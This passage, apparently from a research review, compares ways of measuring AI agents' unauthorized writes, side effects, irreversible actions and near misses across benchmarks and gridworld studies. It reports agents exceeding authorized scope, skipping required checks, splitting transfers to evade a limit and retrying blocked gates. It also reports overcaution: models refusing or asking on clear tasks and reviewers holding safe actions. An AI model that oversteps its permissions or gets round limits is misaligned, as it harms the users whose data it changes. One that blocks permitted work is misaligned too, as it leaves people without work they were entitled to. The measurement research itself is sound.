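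An agent that guesses correctly therefore succeeds under Ji and colleagues' scoring but commits a violation under SABench's. SABench's scoring suits a safety measure better because a correct guess is a near miss. The agent would have changed the wrong object if the user had meant the other one. However, an empty authorization set can be too strict. If "the customer database" in the example could mean either database, even the checked run's 40 deletions count as unauthorized, although the agent took sensible care.

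The rate also depends on the denominator. In Ji and colleagues' tests, agents went beyond the intended target or scope in 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which they acted, and in 27.0% to 46.3% of all runs, including those in which they stopped or asked. The abstract gives the higher range as a share of "runs", without specifying that the agent acted, and Serdar and Mertayak repeat it that way.

People do not always agree on whether a write was authorized. For *Task Success Is Not Enough*, three volunteers judged 106 writes and reached a clear majority on only 78. The majority agreed with the scoring program on 72 of those. In the other six, the majority accepted a write that the program had flagged, which suggests that the benchmark is somewhat strict.

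The paper also recalculated its results under more permissive boundaries:

| Boundary | Runs with a violation | Rank correlation of models with the default |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 15.2% | – |
| Also allow minor bookkeeping | 15.2% | 1.00 |
| Also allow any change to an object the user authorized changing | 13.3% | 0.96 |
| Count only writes visible outside the workspace | 7.6% | 0.83 |

Using the last boundary halves the rate but changes the ranking of the models much less. Such scores are therefore more reliable for comparing models than for estimating how often an agent exceeds its permission.

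### Credit for doing nothing

An agent that does nothing would have an unauthorized-write rate of zero on SABench. It would also be scored as meeting the goal in 22% of tasks, because the ambiguous tasks set no goal. Real models show a milder form of this problem. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest violation rate, but it asked a question instead of acting in 17.3% of the tasks where the request was clear, the highest rate of any model tested. The smaller Gemini 3 Flash did so in only 2.6% of those tasks but made unauthorized writes more than twice as often.

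*Task Success Is Not Enough* added an instruction to 115 of its tasks telling the agent to stop and ask before any write that would reach outsiders or change an object the user had not named. For GPT-5.4, the share of runs with a violation fell from 18.3% to 5.2%, but the share that met the goal also fell, from 95.7% to 79.1%. Two other models showed similar trade-offs. Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much harm the prevented writes would have done, which the benchmark does not measure.

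Reporting task success alongside violations reveals agents that avoid violations by doing nothing, but not whether an agent failed because it refused, asked a sensible question or crashed. Several benchmarks therefore classify what happened when the agent didn't act. Hu and colleagues give no safety credit for a refusal if the task could have been done safely. Liu and colleagues distinguish agents that block a danger and abandon the task from those that block it and finish safely. The software around the model also affects the result. In Ji and colleagues' tests, one OpenAI model asked for clarification in 31.8% of runs in OpenAI's own coding agent and 10.5% in another.

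Serdar and Mertayak measure both errors directly by describing to a model 106 actions that an agent is about to take, with the available evidence, and asking it to allow each one or hold it for review. Models wrongly held 28.1% of the actions that should have gone ahead and wrongly allowed 1.0% of those that should not. When a majority of three human raters decides which actions should have gone ahead, the first figure rises to 41.1%, while the second stays near 1% or below.

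A model that catches unsafe actions as a reviewer can still overstep as an agent. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 was tested in both roles. As a reviewer, it allowed none of the 50 unsafe actions and wrongly held 16 of the 56 safe ones, which on its own would suggest that its main fault was excessive caution. As an agent in Ji and colleagues' tests, it went beyond the intended target or scope in 27% to 28% of runs. The reviewer had all the relevant evidence and only had to give a verdict, whereas the agent had to finish a task, often from an incomplete request.

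## How are side effects and irreversible actions measured?

Measures of side effects and reversibility show how much an agent changed and whether those changes can be undone, regardless of what the user permitted. An authorization set only separates permitted changes from forbidden ones. For example, a user can delete an unauthorized comment in seconds, but a deletion that the user approved may be permanent.

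### What to compare the final state with

To count side effects, a tester needs a baseline state to compare with the environment's final state. The simplest baseline is the state at the start of the run. The tester can also use the state the environment would have reached if the agent had done nothing, or the state after a careful completion of the task.

Suppose the sandbox for the customer database also simulates customers, and 15 of them open accounts in the live database near the end of each run. The table shows how many accounts differ from each baseline when the run ends.

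| Run | Starting state | If the agent had done nothing | After careful completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checked or lucky | 55 | 40 | 0 |
| Blocked | 15 | 0 | 40 |
| Harmful | 1,215 | 1,200 | 1,240 |

The starting state is a poor baseline for a busy system because the count includes the 15 new accounts, which were unrelated to the agent. The do-nothing baseline removes them but counts the 40 deletions the engineer requested, so a perfect run looks worse than a blocked one. The careful-completion baseline gives the perfect run a score of 0, but it also counts unfinished work, so the blocked run scores 40. If the tester reports missing changes separately, the side effects come to 0 for the blocked run and 1,200 for the harmful one. SABench subtracts authorized writes, which works in nearly the same way.

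The do-nothing baseline is easy to produce in a sandbox because the tester can reset the sandbox and run the simulated customers without an agent. The careful-completion baseline takes more work because somebody has to determine the right result in advance, and many tasks have several right results.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Approved Actions*, built a program that makes this comparison while an agent works. In their example, an agent marks an invoice as paid, and a database trigger (a rule that runs automatically when a table changes) also inserts a notification that nobody approved. Counting the writes named in tool calls would miss the notification, because the agent's call includes only the invoice. The program inspects the changes before the database makes them permanent and cancels them if they differ from the approved outcome. On twelve business tasks, it accepted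 every clean run and rejected the mismatch in all 39 combinations of a task and a planted fault. But one of its settings compares only the type of operation, the table and the number of writes, so it would pass an agent that deleted 40 real customers instead of 40 test accounts from the same table.

Evaluators who know the correct result in advance can also detect errors that produce no warning. In *Look Before You Leap*, Althoubi (2026) determined the correct outcome of 640 edits to Python files, then applied each edit in several formats. When the file had shifted by one line, edits that identified their target by line number corrupted 99.1% of the files without an error message. Edits that quoted the exact code they were replacing never changed the wrong place, but they succeeded in only 17.6% of the trials in which the file had changed. The rest failed with an error, which an agent can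 recover from.

### Penalties for lost options

Before language models could use tools, researchers mostly studied side effects in reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward. A reward for reaching a goal gives the agent no reason to avoid breaking things on the way. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) tests for this with a small puzzle in which a box blocks the direct path to the goal. The agent is rewarded only for reaching the goal, but a hidden score subtracts 5 points if the box ends up against a wall and 10 if it ends up in a corner, where the agent can no longer move it.

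Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, proposed subtracting a penalty from the reward according to how many states the agent has put out of reach:

penalty = (1/|S|) × Σ max(R(b, s) − R(c, s), 0)

Here b is the baseline state, c is the current state, and the sum runs over every state s in S, the set of all |S| possible states. R(b, s) is the reachability of s from b. It is 1 if s and b are the same state, shrinks as the number of steps from b to s grows, and is 0 if the agent can never get from b to s. A simpler version sets R to 1 for every reachable state.

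An older measure depended only on whether the agent could still get back to the baseline, so breaking one vase received the same penalty as breaking a hundred. Relative reachability is more sensitive to the amount of damage, but only up to a point. Suppose deleted customer records can't be recovered, and each combination of present and missing records is one state. In the simpler version, deleting k records makes a fraction 1 − 2^(−k) of the states unreachable. The penalty is 0.5 for one record, 0.75 for two and 0.999 for ten, so ten deletions and 1,200 receive almost the same penalty.

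Krakovna and colleagues also showed that the baseline can create bad incentives. In one puzzle, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry customer. With the starting state as the baseline, the agent took the sushi off the belt because the customer eating it would be irreversible. In another, the agent earned a reward for rescuing a vase from the end of a belt. With the do-nothing baseline, in which the vase breaks, some versions of the agent collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt. Similarly, a software agent asked to save files from an automatic clean-up could improve its score by deleting them afterwards.

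Their remedy was to compare each action with doing nothing at that moment only. This "stepwise" baseline prevented both behaviours, although the agent has to simulate the future to notice delayed damage. The baseline fails when doing nothing is itself disastrous. For example, a driver who does nothing on a winding road will crash, so the measure assigns no penalty for spilling coffee in the car.

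Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, used the same baseline but replaced reachable states with achievable goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent a set of auxiliary goals and penalizes any action that changes how well it could pursue them:

penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

adjusted reward = R(s, a) − λ × penalty(s, a) / scale(s)

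Qᵢ(s, a) is the most reward the agent could expect for auxiliary goal i after taking action a in state s, and ∅ means doing nothing. R is the reward for the task, λ sets the penalty's strength, and the scale is the total reward the agent could expect across all the auxiliary goals if it did nothing. For example, deleting the customer table would incur a penalty under any goal that involves writing to customers or billing them.

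Although the auxiliary goals were random, the agent with this penalty got the best outcome in all five gridworlds tested. An agent using relative reachability with the do-nothing baseline did so in three, and an agent with no penalty did so in two. Turner and colleagues attribute the gap to their choice of baseline and to penalizing gains as well as losses. They expect relative reachability to do as well with the same choices.

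Gridworlds have only dozens of states. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) presents a harder test based on the Game of Life, a grid on which cells live or die depending on their neighbours. Agents earn points for building or removing patterns, but none for fragile green patterns. The side-effect score compares the green cells at the end with those in a run without the agent, averaged over 1,000 states because some cells appear at random. Agents trained only for points completed their tasks but did a lot of damage. A penalty based on the starting state encouraged agents to destroy the sources of new cells, much like taking the sushi off the belt.

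Attainable utility preservation reduced side effects in SafeLife, but more on some tasks than on others. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) used a single auxiliary goal derived from random exploration. On a task with random cells, the agent earned 111% of an unpenalized agent's reward with 39% of its side effects, but on a removal task it eliminated only about a quarter of the side effects.

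### What carried over to software

The formulas are hard to apply to an agent that uses real software. Krakovna and colleagues computed reachability between every pair of states, which they describe as intractable for anything more complex than a gridworld. The 40 test accounts alone have about a trillion possible states, since each record can be present or deleted. Attainable utility preservation doesn't compare every pair of states, but it needs a learned estimate for each auxiliary goal. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) also sum differences from a cautious default action, but they replace the learned estimates with scores from any source, including smaller language models.

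The tests have been easier to reuse. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) runs language-model agents on five of the gridworlds and on text versions of the same problems, such as a database migration. In its box puzzle, the shortcut earns a visible reward of 45 and a hidden score of 35, while the safe detour earns 43 on both. The instructions never mention safety. Sandbox tests of office and coding agents work the same way when they assign a task and score damage that the instructions did not mention.

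SafeLife's averaging is useful for software too. If simulated customers behave at random, two runs without an agent may end differently, so the tester needs several such runs to know how much change is normal.

### Levels of reversibility

A count of 1,200 deleted records doesn't show whether the firm can get them back. For software, it helps to distinguish four levels:

| Level | What recovery takes | In the harmful run |
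|---|---|---|
| Undo by the agent | The agent has the old contents and can write them back | It copied the 1,200 records before deleting them |
| Undo by an administrator | Someone with more access reverses the change | An archive that only an administrator can open still holds the records |
| Recovery from backup at a cost | The firm restores an older copy and loses or re-enters later work | Last night's backup holds most of the records |
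| No recovery | Nothing holds the old contents | The firm has no backup |

Waghmare and Sufi (2026) sort actions into five classes in *Can You Undo It?*: no effect, restorable, compensable, hard to recover and irreversible. A compensable action has no exact undo, but another action can reach an acceptable result at a known cost, as when a traveller cancels a ticket for a fee. The "hard to recover" class covers any recovery that needs another person, so it would include an administrator's undo and most restorations from backup. A harm measure should separate those two, because an administrator's undo may take a minute and lose nothing, while restoring from backup may lose a day's work.

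The same tool can fall into different classes depending on where the agent uses it, so a tester cannot assign a class from the tool's name alone. Waghmare and Sufi typed drafts into web forms, closed the tab and reopened it. Unsaved text in a plain text box came back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and text in a richer editor was lost in all three.

### Actions and their consequences

Reversing an action may leave its consequences in place. An agent can delete an email from the sent folder, but the recipient may already have read it. Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for exact restoration: a full record of the earlier state, the authority to write it back without anyone's help, and no outsider who has seen, received or acted on the change.

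In *Revisable by Design*, Zhai, Li and Wang (2026) treat a sent email as compensable because the sender can send a correction, while Waghmare and Sufi treat intended delivery to outsiders as irreversible. A correction can repair a wrong meeting time but not a leaked trade secret. The irreversible label seems better for a sandbox, which has no real recipient to show whether a correction would have worked. However, it puts trivial and disastrous emails in the same class, as does SABench's count of writes visible outside the workspace.

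Similarly, if the agent deletes the 1,200 accounts and restores them an hour later, the final state shows no damage. At a real firm, customers would have been unable to log in for that hour, and some might have left. The tester can catch this by recording how long each harmful change lasted.

### How common are irreversible tool calls?

Anthropic estimated in February 2026 that 0.8% of agents' actions appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. The estimate comes from 998,481 tool calls sampled from its public API. Anthropic's own model, Claude, labeled the calls, and the data do not separate real work from tests. Sampling individual calls also gives more weight to long coding sessions than to short jobs. Anthropic could not reconstruct how calls combine, so a deletion could be labeled irreversible even if the agent had saved a copy first.

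A small share of calls can affect many runs. If each call had an independent 0.8% chance of being irreversible, about a third of 50-call runs would contain at least one irreversible call. The true share of runs is probably different because such calls are likely to cluster in certain jobs, such as answering customers. The 0.8% also measures exposure rather than harm, since users may have wanted most of the irreversible emails sent.

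Counting tools gives a very different figure. Waghmare and Sufi labelled 536 tools that agents can reach through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to software, and classed 115 (21.5%) as irreversible. These labels are drafts, and Sufi reviewed a sample of them, mostly by approving ratings that an AI system proposed. Only 75 of the 148 reviewed ratings matched the drafts, and 67 were higher.

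Zhai and colleagues turn a count of tools into a "reversibility ratio" for each task:

ρ = (tools that change nothing + tools with an exact undo) ÷ all tools available

They infer that a run of n actions will contain, on average, at least (1 − ρ)n actions that are costly or impossible to undo. That holds only if the tools that take such actions make up at least as large a share of the agent's calls as of its toolset. An agent with one irreversible tool among ten may never use it or may use it constantly. The gap between 21.5% of tools and 0.8% of calls suggests that agents mostly use the safer tools, although the two figures come from different software and rely on different definitions.

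### Recording a way back

*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that plans how to undo each state-changing tool call before the agent makes it. The program uses a manually written table of ways to reverse each tool's effects to find a sequence of undo steps, and scores each step from 0 to 1. An exact undo scores up to 1, a step that only compensates for the effect loses points for fees or anything else left over, and an irreversible effect scores 0. The whole sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, and the program blocks the call if that score is below 0.80. For example, with full confidence in the table and a loss of 0.3 for a cancellation fee, a booking would score 0.7 and be blocked.

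Kang and colleagues tested the method with six models on three kinds of simulated customer service. The average task reward rose in 8 of the 18 combinations, with the clearest gains among weaker models on airline tasks. It often fell in the others, perhaps because the program also blocked changes that customers had asked for. Kang and colleagues point out that reward does not measure prevented harm. The program also never carries out the undo steps, so the score reflects only what the table's author believes about recovery.

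Waghmare and Sufi count an action as restorable only if there is a saved copy of the earlier state, a stated method of restoring it, and a period for keeping the copy. In their tests of such undo methods, restoring a saved file always recovered the original, but it erased a colleague's work if the colleague had edited the file in the meantime. A program that merged the two versions kept that work when the edits were in separate paragraphs and left the decision to a person when they were on the same line. In Git, which programmers use to track versions of code, the standard command for undoing the agent's commit removed a colleague's later commit from the branch and left the agent's in place.

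*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026), a survey of 435 works on agents with lasting memory and other stored state, calls rollback the rarest capability in the life cycle of that state. Sandboxes are well suited to testing rollback because a tester can let the agent do damage, simulate other people's later work and then try to reverse the damage. The choice of baseline affects the result here too. If the firm reverses the harmful run by restoring a copy from the start of the run, all 1,200 customers return and the 15 new accounts disappear. The recovery would look perfect against the starting-state baseline, but the do-nothing baseline would show 15 lost customers.

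## Is there an equivalent of time-to-collision for an agent?

Time-to-collision has four properties that make it useful for measuring near misses:

- It varies continuously, so analysts can rank encounters by severity and set a threshold anywhere. *AgentDrive* (2026), a dataset of simulated driving scenarios, uses 1 second for a near miss and 0.5 seconds for an unsafe event.
- It reaches zero at the collision, so close calls and crashes lie on the same scale.
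- It assumes that nobody brakes or swerves, so a quick reaction afterwards does not erase the danger.
- Analysts can calculate it at any moment of an encounter, whether or not a crash follows.

None of the measures that researchers have tried on agents has all four, though most have at least one.

### Counting the steps before harm

The most literal equivalent is the number of tool calls left before the harm. Suppose the agent in the harmful database run makes three calls: it connects, lists the accounts from 9000 up, and deletes them. The count starts at 3 and reaches 0 when the accounts are deleted.

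A tester can know this count only after the harm has happened, and a run without harm has no count. To give the lucky run a value, the tester has to assume that the settings file named the live database. The count then falls from 3 to 0, as in the harmful run.

The count also depends on what a step is. If an agent puts all three commands into one script, it starts one call away from harm. If it deletes the accounts one at a time, the first loss still comes after three calls, but 1,199 more follow.

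A more basic problem is that agents have no equivalent of speed and course. Time-to-collision assumes constant motion, and *Comparison-Based Ordinal Learning for Proactive Driving Risk Assessment* (2026) points out that this assumption becomes unreliable when road users accelerate, steer or react to each other. But a car's momentum limits how wrong the assumption can be over a second or two. An agent's earlier calls don't limit its next one in this way, so it can delete a table right after ten harmless reads.

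Engineers can avoid guessing what a driver will do by assuming the worst. *A Time-to-Collision Barrier Function Approach to Collision Avoidance for Stochastic Systems* (2026) calculates the time to a collision if one party does nothing and the other chases it at maximum speed and acceleration. For a software agent, the equivalent would be the fewest calls it would need to cause the harm with its given permissions. Just before the deletion, that number is one in the harmful run. It is three in both the checked and lucky runs (edit the settings file, reconnect, delete), provided the agent can edit that file. Because this number measures the agent's permissions, it doesn't show how careful the agent is.

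### Skipped checks with a lucky outcome

Rabinovich and colleagues could count missing checks in the airline tasks without a law of motion, because these checks concern what information the agent had when it acted. Their method uses ToolGuard to work out which lookups a policy requires. ToolGuard uses a language model to turn written company policies into code, which it normally runs before an action to block violations.

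Rabinovich and colleagues run it on finished trajectories instead. If the code needs a fact that the agent never looked up, but the final state is still correct, the run contains a latent policy failure, which they also call a near miss. The most common was moving a customer to a new flight without checking that the flight's status was "available".

The 8% to 17% given earlier becomes 4% to 8.5% as a share of all runs, including those with no state-changing calls. The rate also depends on the code used to search the runs. One researcher labelled about 400 runs by hand and found near misses in 7%. Search code written by Claude Sonnet 4 matched those labels exactly, while code written by GPT-5.1-Codex failed to detect many lookups the agents had made and gave a rate of 17% to 20%.

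A good surrogate should rise and fall with the harm. Rabinovich and colleagues found no clear relationship between a model's near-miss rate and its rate of outright policy violations. GPT-5 chat had the highest near-miss rate (17.3% of state-changing runs) but the lowest violation rate (12% of all runs). Six models are too few to establish whether the two rates are related, and the definitions partly explain the result. A run that skips a check counts as a near miss if the customer told the truth and as a violation if the customer didn't, so the same skipped check can't add to both counts. Counting every skipped check, whatever the outcome, would be a fairer test.

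*PolicyGuide* reports the measure per call. In runs that ended correctly, a GPT-5.4 agent with no added safeguards made 25.4% of its successful changes on airline tasks without a required lookup, and 47.6% on retail tasks. Adding one kind of policy guard raised the airline agent's success rate from 64% to 71%, but raised its near-miss rate to 32.5%. This may be because runs that used to fail now succeeded and entered the count.

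On telecom tasks, the near-miss rate was zero for every system, but under a fuller rubric, the agent without safeguards followed the required procedure in only 28 of 79 successful runs. Telecom rules mostly concern the order of steps and what the customer has said or done, so checking for missing lookups cannot detect violations of those rules.

Like time-to-collision, a skipped check still counts when the agent avoids harm by luck. But it is a yes-or-no measure, so it doesn't show how close the agent came to harm, and it only works where a policy depends on a fact the agent can look up.

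### How much evidence must be missing

*EpiSEM-Bench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures distance from harm in facts, using 300 pairs of tasks. The tasks in each pair have the same request and tools, but different facts make the operation safe in one and prohibited in the other. In one pair, the user asks the agent to delete a retired production database, which is allowed only if the last good backup is at most six days old. In the safe version, the latest backup succeeded and the last good one is three days old. In the prohibited version, the latest backup failed and the last good one is 13 days old. The tools carry out the deletion in both versions.

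Four facts are critical here: that the database is a production database, whether the latest backup succeeded, the age of the last good backup, and the maximum age allowed. The researchers hide critical facts from the tools' answers, starting with one at a time and moving on to larger combinations, until the agent carries out the prohibited operation. The Safety Boundary Margin is the average of how much they had to hide:

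SBM = (1/N) × Σ mᵢ / (cᵢ + 1)

N is the number of pairs, cᵢ is the number of critical facts in pair i, and mᵢ is the smallest number of hidden facts at which the agent acted unsafely. If the agent acts unsafely with no facts hidden, mᵢ is 0. If no combination of hidden facts makes it act unsafely, mᵢ is cᵢ + 1. An agent that deletes the database only when two of the four facts are hidden scores 2/5, or 0.4, on that task.

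Across ten models, the margin ranged from 7.8% for Qwen3-14B to 84.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna. In an ordinary test, with all the facts available, GPT-6 Luna acted unsafely on 3.0% of tasks and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on 4.0%, but their margins were 84.8% and 68.4%. A near-miss measure is supposed to reveal differences that an ordinary test misses, although Zhang and colleagues did not test whether the margin predicts harm outside the benchmark.

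An agent that always refuses gets a perfect margin, as it would on SABench. GPT-6 Luna completed only 51% of the safe tasks, compared with 92% for Qwen3-14B. But many of Qwen's successes were lucky. In a version of the test with an audit tool for recovering the hidden facts, Qwen completed 94.7% of the safe tasks but recovered the facts first in only 15.4%.

The margin is also sensitive to chance, because each combination of hidden facts gets one recorded run and a single unsafe run sets the boundary. Suppose an agent has a 3% chance of acting unsafely, however much it knows. A task with four critical facts has 16 combinations, including the one with nothing hidden, and the agent would act unsafely under at least one of them about 39% of the time. With seven facts and 128 combinations, that rises to about 98%. GPT-6 Luna acted unsafely under at least one combination on 21.0% of tasks, but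 on average under only 7.9% of the combinations tested. Missing facts did make it less safe than its 3.0% baseline, but the 21.0% figure overstates the increase.

Like time-to-collision, the margin is graded and has a meaningful zero, at which the agent does harm even when no evidence is missing. But its unit is as arbitrary as a step. An agent that fails after losing one fact scores 1/3 if the tester lists two critical facts and 1/5 if the tester lists four. The margin also takes many runs to calculate, so it describes how an agent behaves on a task, not how close one run came to harm.

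### The probability of going on to a violation

Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026), in *SAFETYDRIFT*, estimate a risk at every step of a run. They track the most sensitive data the agent has seen, the most powerful kind of tool it has used, and whether its actions can be undone. Twelve rules convert these into one of five levels. From 285 runs of Claude Sonnet on simulated office and technical tasks, they estimated how likely each level is to lead to each of the others at the next step:

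| Current level | Safe | Mild | Elevated | Critical | Violated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.54 | 0.32 | 0.14 | – | – |
| Mild | – | 0.74 | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| Elevated | – | – | 0.81 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| Critical | – | – | – | 0.93 | 0.07 |
| Violated | – | – | – | – | 1.00 |

This is a Markov chain, a model in which the next level depends only on the present one. If P is the table written as a matrix, then

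probability of a violation within h steps = the entry of Pʰ in the row for the current level and the column for "violated"

From the mild level, the probability of a violation within five steps is 46.3%. The same matrix gives the expected number of steps to a violation, which is the closest of these measures to a literal time-to-collision. That number is about 11 from the mild level and 14 from the critical level.

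The order is backwards, and the five-step probabilities have the same problem (29.5% from critical), because the matrix pools different kinds of task. Mild levels occur mostly in research and communication tasks, where every run ended in a violation, while critical levels are spread over all the tasks. Dhodapkar and Pishori therefore fit a separate matrix for each of four task types. In communication tasks, the five-step probability is 85.1% from mild and 96.9% from elevated. In system administration and debugging, it is below 5% from any level.

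The model also implies that every agent will eventually commit a violation if left unsupervised, because risk can only rise in the table and no level represents a finished task. As the paper acknowledges, real agents finish and stop, so only the probabilities over a limited number of steps have practical meaning.

In 72 further runs, a monitor based on the four matrices flagged 94.7% of the runs that ended in a violation, on average 3.7 steps before the violation, and wrongly flagged 11.8% of the others. A language model that judged each step separately flagged 52.6% of the runs that ended in a violation and wrongly flagged 38.2% of the others.

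The test gives little evidence that following an agent's steps improves the forecast, because the type of task alone predicts the outcome of nearly every run. Across all 357 runs, violations occurred in 180 of the 200 data-handling and communication runs, but in only 6 of the 157 technical ones. A rule that flagged every data-handling and communication run, without looking at any steps, would have caught 96.8% of the violations and wrongly flagged 11.7% of the clean runs.

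The violations may not be harms either. A run counts as a violation if the agent sees sensitive data and then takes an irreversible action over the network, such as sending an email. The rules have no access to the email's contents, so an agent that removes all the private details before sending a summary gets the same label as one that leaks them.

### Attempts that something blocked

The blocked database run is a near miss by definition, and similar attempts happen in real work. Anthropic's internal log of agents' misbehaviour includes attempts to run migrations (changes to a database's structure) against a production database.

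*The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) compares blocked attempts with completed violations. Two older models, Llama 3.1 and Mistral 7B, controlled a simulated bank with a limit of $1,000 per transfer. One version of the bank blocked prohibited transfers and the other let them through. On requests that required arithmetic, Llama attempted a violation in 82% of cases and completed one in 41%, which suggests that only half of attempts would have caused harm.

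That gap may come from the denominator. The paper describes 50 cases of each kind in each version of the bank, but its total of 100 for this comparison seems to combine the two versions. If so, all 41 completed violations came from the 50 cases in which the bank allowed them, which is also 82%, and every blocked attempt would have become a violation without the block.

Even then, counting blocked attempts would miss some violations. The bank's policy also prohibited splitting a large payment to avoid the limit. In one example from the version that let violations through, the agent sent $2,000 as two transfers of $1,000. A block on transfers above $1,000 would not have stopped either transfer.

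In ordinary work, many blocks have nothing to do with harm. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) ran 12 coding agents under security restrictions like those of a large company, without telling the agents about them. Under the strictest policy, 675 of 2,051 runs (about a third) hit at least one block. The share was 14.4% on tasks whose standard solution still worked under the restrictions, and 67.8% on tasks that the restrictions made impossible. The number of blocks mostly reflects how badly a task fits the policy. Some blocks only stopped an agent from downloading software from an unapproved site.

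Retries inflate the count further. Davidovich and colleagues recorded an average of 10.5 blocked network requests per run that had any, compared with 1.4 for blocked attempts to use administrator powers. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), coding agents tried to pass a closed gate in 5 of 90 steps, and in one run the agent sent seven requests, which a tester could count as one attempt or seven. Conversely, one block can cover several commands. *The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not* (2026) examines 64 blocked commands from seven weeks of real research work. In 54 of them, the agent had chained several commands together and only one part had triggered the rule, so the block also stopped harmless commands.

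A total can also hide differences between types of attempts. *RecreationWorld* (2026) counts attempts to reach prohibited resources, whether they succeed, fail or are blocked. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made the second-most attempts to reach the network but the fewest to open protected files. The paper notes that its count does not establish that an agent gained access or meant any harm.

The number of blocks also depends on the safeguard. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* describes an experiment in which one permission request in each coding session showed a clearly dangerous command. Human testers refused 143 of 1,053 such commands, while auto mode, an AI classifier that approves or blocks actions, stopped 937. Judged by blocks, the same agent would look more than six times as dangerous under auto mode. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that one customer's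 team found a block in roughly 10% of its sessions. Without knowing how many of the blocked actions would have done damage, we can't tell whether the agents were reckless or the classifier was cautious.

In a sandbox, unlike on a road, a tester can restore the state from just before a call was blocked, remove the restriction and repeat the call. If harm follows, the original attempt was a near miss. Counting each run once, or each object the agent tried to change once, keeps retries from inflating the total.

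### The measures on the customer database

| Measure | Checked | Lucky | Blocked | Harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls left, just before the deletion | No value | No value | No value | 1 |
| Skipped check with a correct result | No | Yes | Not counted | Not counted |
| Safety Boundary Margin of an agent that behaves this way | At least 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Probability of a violation within five more steps | 46% | 46% | 46% | About 30% |
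| Blocked attempts | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Outside conditions that would have to differ for harm to occur | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

To illustrate the margin, suppose the two critical facts are the database's name in the settings file, which shows that it is the live database, and that accounts numbered 9000 and up belong to real customers. An agent that checks will see the name and stop. It scores 1/3 if it deletes the accounts once the name is hidden, and more if it still doesn't delete them at that point. An agent that never checks will delete the accounts with both facts available, so it scores 0 whether its actual run was lucky, blocked or harmful.

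The fourth row uses the pooled matrix from *SAFETYDRIFT*. It treats customer records as sensitive, the fake accounts as internal data, and a database write as a file write. The harmful run then ends at the elevated level and the other three end at mild, so the forecast is lowest for the harmful run, after 1,200 customers have lost their accounts. The rules were designed around data leaks and don't count the deletion as a violation. If the tester classified the database connection as network access, the harmful run would count as a violation.

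The last row counts the conditions in the definition of a near miss. The checked run scores 2 because harm would have required both a different settings file and a database that returned a false name. Like time-to-collision, this count reaches zero when the harm occurs, and a run does not score better for being lucky. But a wrong settings file, which is an ordinary mistake, counts the same as a database that returns a false name, which hardly ever happens.

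Probabilities would solve that problem. If the settings file names the live database in one job out of 50, and half of the accounts that agents use can write to it, an unchecked deletion has a 1% chance of causing harm, provided the two are unrelated. The result is continuous, but the firm has to supply both figures, because a sandbox can only show how often the agent skips the check. (Testers can also estimate a model's elicitation probability, the chance that it produces one particular harmful output, which matters mainly for rare failures.)

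### Does acting on predicted risk make agents safer?

A car can brake automatically when time-to-collision becomes too short. Predictive guardrails attempt something similar for agents by having a language model forecast the consequences of an action before the agent takes it. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, November 2026) tested two versions. In one, the agent could ask for a forecast and ignore it. In the other, a gate checked proposed actions and sent risky ones back for revision.

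The table shows each agent's results without forecasts and with the gate. The digital tasks are office-style workflows scored from 0 to 100, and the household tasks take place in a simulated home. "Safe success" is the share of household runs that completed the task and passed every safety check.

| Agent's model | Digital: safety | Digital: task completion | Household: safe success |
|---|---|---|---|
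| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 → 85.1 | 83.6 → 82.4 | 23.0% → 22.4% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 69.5 → 72.2 | 88.1 → 88.2 | 20.4% → 33.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 → 74.5 | 85.7 → 77.3 | 28.3% → 21.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 72.5 → 78.3 | 89.8 → 85.2 | 27.5% → 26.0% |

The gate improved safety on the digital tasks for all four models, although three completed less of their work. On the household tasks, it helped only Gemini. The gate also increased the text the models processed about sixfold on digital tasks and threefold on household tasks. Optional forecasts had less effect, changing the digital safety score by between −3.4 and +2.6 points. Agents that asked for a forecast usually changed their action afterwards, but seldom to a safer one.

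The forecasts were weak. On recorded runs, several models missed many more of the risky actions when they had to predict risk beyond the next step. Their overall accuracy stayed fairly stable, but most actions are harmless, so a model can be right most of the time and still miss many of the risky ones.

Zhao and colleagues then tested whether the gains depended on the forecasts being right. With Qwen on the digital tasks, replacing the forecast's content with irrelevant text raised the safety score by another 3.5 points and lowered task completion by 10.5. Inverting the forecasts produced the highest safety score, 90.1, but task completion fell to 13.7. Some of the gate's benefit therefore seems to come from obstructing the agent, so a safety score alone is a poor test of whether a risk measure works.

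They also replaced the forecast with the actual result by running each proposed action in a separate sandbox first. Qwen's safety score was 84.7, almost the same as the 85.1 with ordinary forecasts. Violations still occurred later in those runs, because checking one action's immediate effect does not show what the agent will do next.

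## What can a check of the final state detect, and what does it miss?

A state check is code that inspects the sandbox after a run and decides by a fixed rule whether a specified harm occurred. It detects damage that is still present when the check runs, is in a place the code reads, and is of a kind the rule covers.

### Building a state check

Khurdi (2026), in *No Task Fails Every Time*, describes how to build one for a simulated company's customer-service and IT-support databases:

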